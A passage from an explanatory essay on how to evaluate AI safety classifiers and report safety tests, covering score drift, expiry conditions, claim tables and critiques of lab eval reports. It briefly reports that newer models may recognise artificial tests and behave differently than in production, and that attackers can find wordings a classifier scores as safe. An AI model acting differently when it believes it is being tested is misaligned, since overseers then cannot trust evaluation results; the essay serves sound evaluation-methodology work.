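With a window of 100 scores, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes that Leong introduced, on average about 40 prompts after they began. A detection counted only if the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change. But most of the altered streams consisted of harmful prompts and the reference was benign, so the shift was large. On mixed everyday traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

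A change in scores is also different from a loss of accuracy. If users send more harmful prompts, D rises although the classifier works as well as before. If attackers find a wording that the classifier scores as safe, their prompts look like ordinary traffic and D may hardly move. The team therefore still needs labelled samples to measure accuracy. It can check the false-alarm rate easily, since almost any random sample of traffic contains plenty of benign prompts. Checking the detection rate takes much more labelling. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the team would have to sample about 500,000 prompts to find 500 harmful ones.

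Tests of whole models can also become outdated because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains, newer models may recognise that a test environment is artificial even if it seemed realistic to older ones. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production. The models' ranking was therefore more reliable than their absolute scores, as it was for the image classifiers retested on new photographs.

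Teams can deal with this by printing an expiry condition next to the score. For the invented test, it might read "Applies to classifier version 4 at a threshold of 0.62. Expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if we change the harm policy, the chatbot starts accepting files, or a labelled sample shows a false-alarm rate above 8%." The team sets the date by judging how fast the traffic changes. An expired score is still a correct record of how the classifier performed in September 2026, but it is no longer a good reason to keep the classifier in service.

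### Marking untested claims

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026) proposes two questions for readers of any safety evaluation: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does the measurement support? She takes them from the journal club where she learned to criticise biology papers. The people who ran the test can answer both questions in a table of claims.

*Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow. It describes a procedure for deciding whether an AI search answer has left out something important about a source, such as the fact that a recommended product review came from a paid affiliate. Each decision depends on four judgements, which can each be yes, no or unresolved. The researchers' software handled all 81 combinations as specified and rejected all 192 records that the researchers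 had deliberately damaged.

Zhou and colleagues list five claims and the evidence each requires. They mark the first, that the software follows its own specification, as completed, and the other four, including the accuracy of a detector and any benefit to users, as "not tested".

Zhou and colleagues apply the same caution to individual cases. They leave the decision unresolved if any of the four judgements is unresolved, which happens in 65 of the 81 possible combinations. A less strict rule would give "no omission" as soon as one judgement ruled an omission out, and would leave only 15 combinations unresolved. They accept that this rule is logically sound, but they want a complete record before anybody closes a case.

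Here is a claim table for the invented classifier. It assumes that the public guard model caught 440 of the harmful prompts.

| Claim | Evidence required | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The harness counts correctly | Gates, planted faults, second scorer | Completed, supported |
| At least 85% detection and at most 8% false alarms on September 2026 prompts | Registered test on held-out prompts | Completed, supported |
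| Catches more than the public guard model | Paired comparison on the same prompts | Completed, inconclusive (450 against 440, p = 0.28) |
| Works in long conversations | Labelled conversations from real traffic | Not tested |
| Withstands attackers who know about it | Live attacks with a fixed definition of success | Not tested |
| Reduces harm | Comparison of outcomes with and without the classifier | Not tested |

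Tests on stored prompts cannot measure the outcome in the last row, which is the one most people care about. A classifier might block 90% of harmful prompts and still prevent very little harm if the blocked users find the same information elsewhere.

A developer can still mislead with such a table by omitting an awkward claim or by marking one as untested after an informal test went badly. The table should therefore be pre-registered with the status column empty, so that the team can fill in the column later but can't quietly remove a row.

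### Which result would have changed the decision?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, sees a more basic problem in how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report their tests for dangerous capabilities. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that the companies publish scores and conclude that the risk is acceptable, but usually don't explain how the conclusion follows or which scores would have changed it. For instance, OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the high-risk level.

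Without a rule, a company can also change how it interprets a test. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic said in its reporting on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered one biology test valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, Anthropic reported that the models were below the threshold on the same test, without repeating the warning. Scoring choices matter as much. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

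His examples are capability tests, but reports on classifiers can have the same gap. Sharma and colleagues require their safeguards to have "reasonable" computing costs and a low false-positive rate, and they conclude that the classifiers are practical to deploy. They state these requirements without numbers, so readers can't tell whether a 2-point increase in refusals would have counted as a failure. They are much more precise about jailbreaks, where they report success against ten questions at two levels of detail.

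A decision can be right even when the tests behind it are inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can help amateurs make biological weapons. It still concludes that Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter precautions, because the tests show that such a risk is plausible. Mowshowitz similarly calls Anthropic's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes" but thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

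This reply works better for precautions than for reassurance. Adding a safeguard because of weak evidence mainly causes inconvenience, but if a company declares a classifier good enough because of weak evidence, people may rely on protection they don't have. Stating what result would overturn a conclusion is therefore most important when the conclusion is reassuring.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They believe many of these assumptions can't be justified well at present. Disclosing them would show regulators where evidence is missing, though a developer might see the weak justifications as a reason to stay silent.

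Companies have reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues kept the architecture of their largest model secret for commercial reasons and gave illustrative costs instead of real ones. Contamination is a third reason, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends preparing for it in benchmarks.

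Each reason covers particular details, and there is usually something useful that a developer can publish in their place.

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Contamination; some contain working attacks | Hash, labelling rules, number of prompts and harmless examples |
| Successful attacks | Security | Number found, hours spent and what the attackers knew |
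| Architecture and true costs | Commercial secrecy | Relative costs, marked as illustrative |
| Production traffic | Users' privacy | Dates, sampling rule and number of conversations |
| Counts, intervals and failed gates | Rarely any | The figures themselves |
| Result that would change the decision | Rarely any | The rule, before the test |

The companies' case is weakest for the last two rows. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer would have rejected a classifier with more than 52 false alarms in 500. Stein-Perlman thinks a company should find it easy to explain what would change its mind. That is probably too optimistic for a decision that combines a dozen kinds of evidence, but a single classifier with two error rates is a simple case.

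If the limit is published, a developer might tune a classifier until it just passes. A held-out split that the team opens only once makes this difficult, and a developer who is still worried can deposit the rule with an outside evaluator before the test and publish it afterwards. Outside evaluators with deep access, such as METR at Anthropic, could also check the private traffic, the attacks and the true costs on everybody's behalf. However, they can check a result against a rule only if the company has written the rule down.
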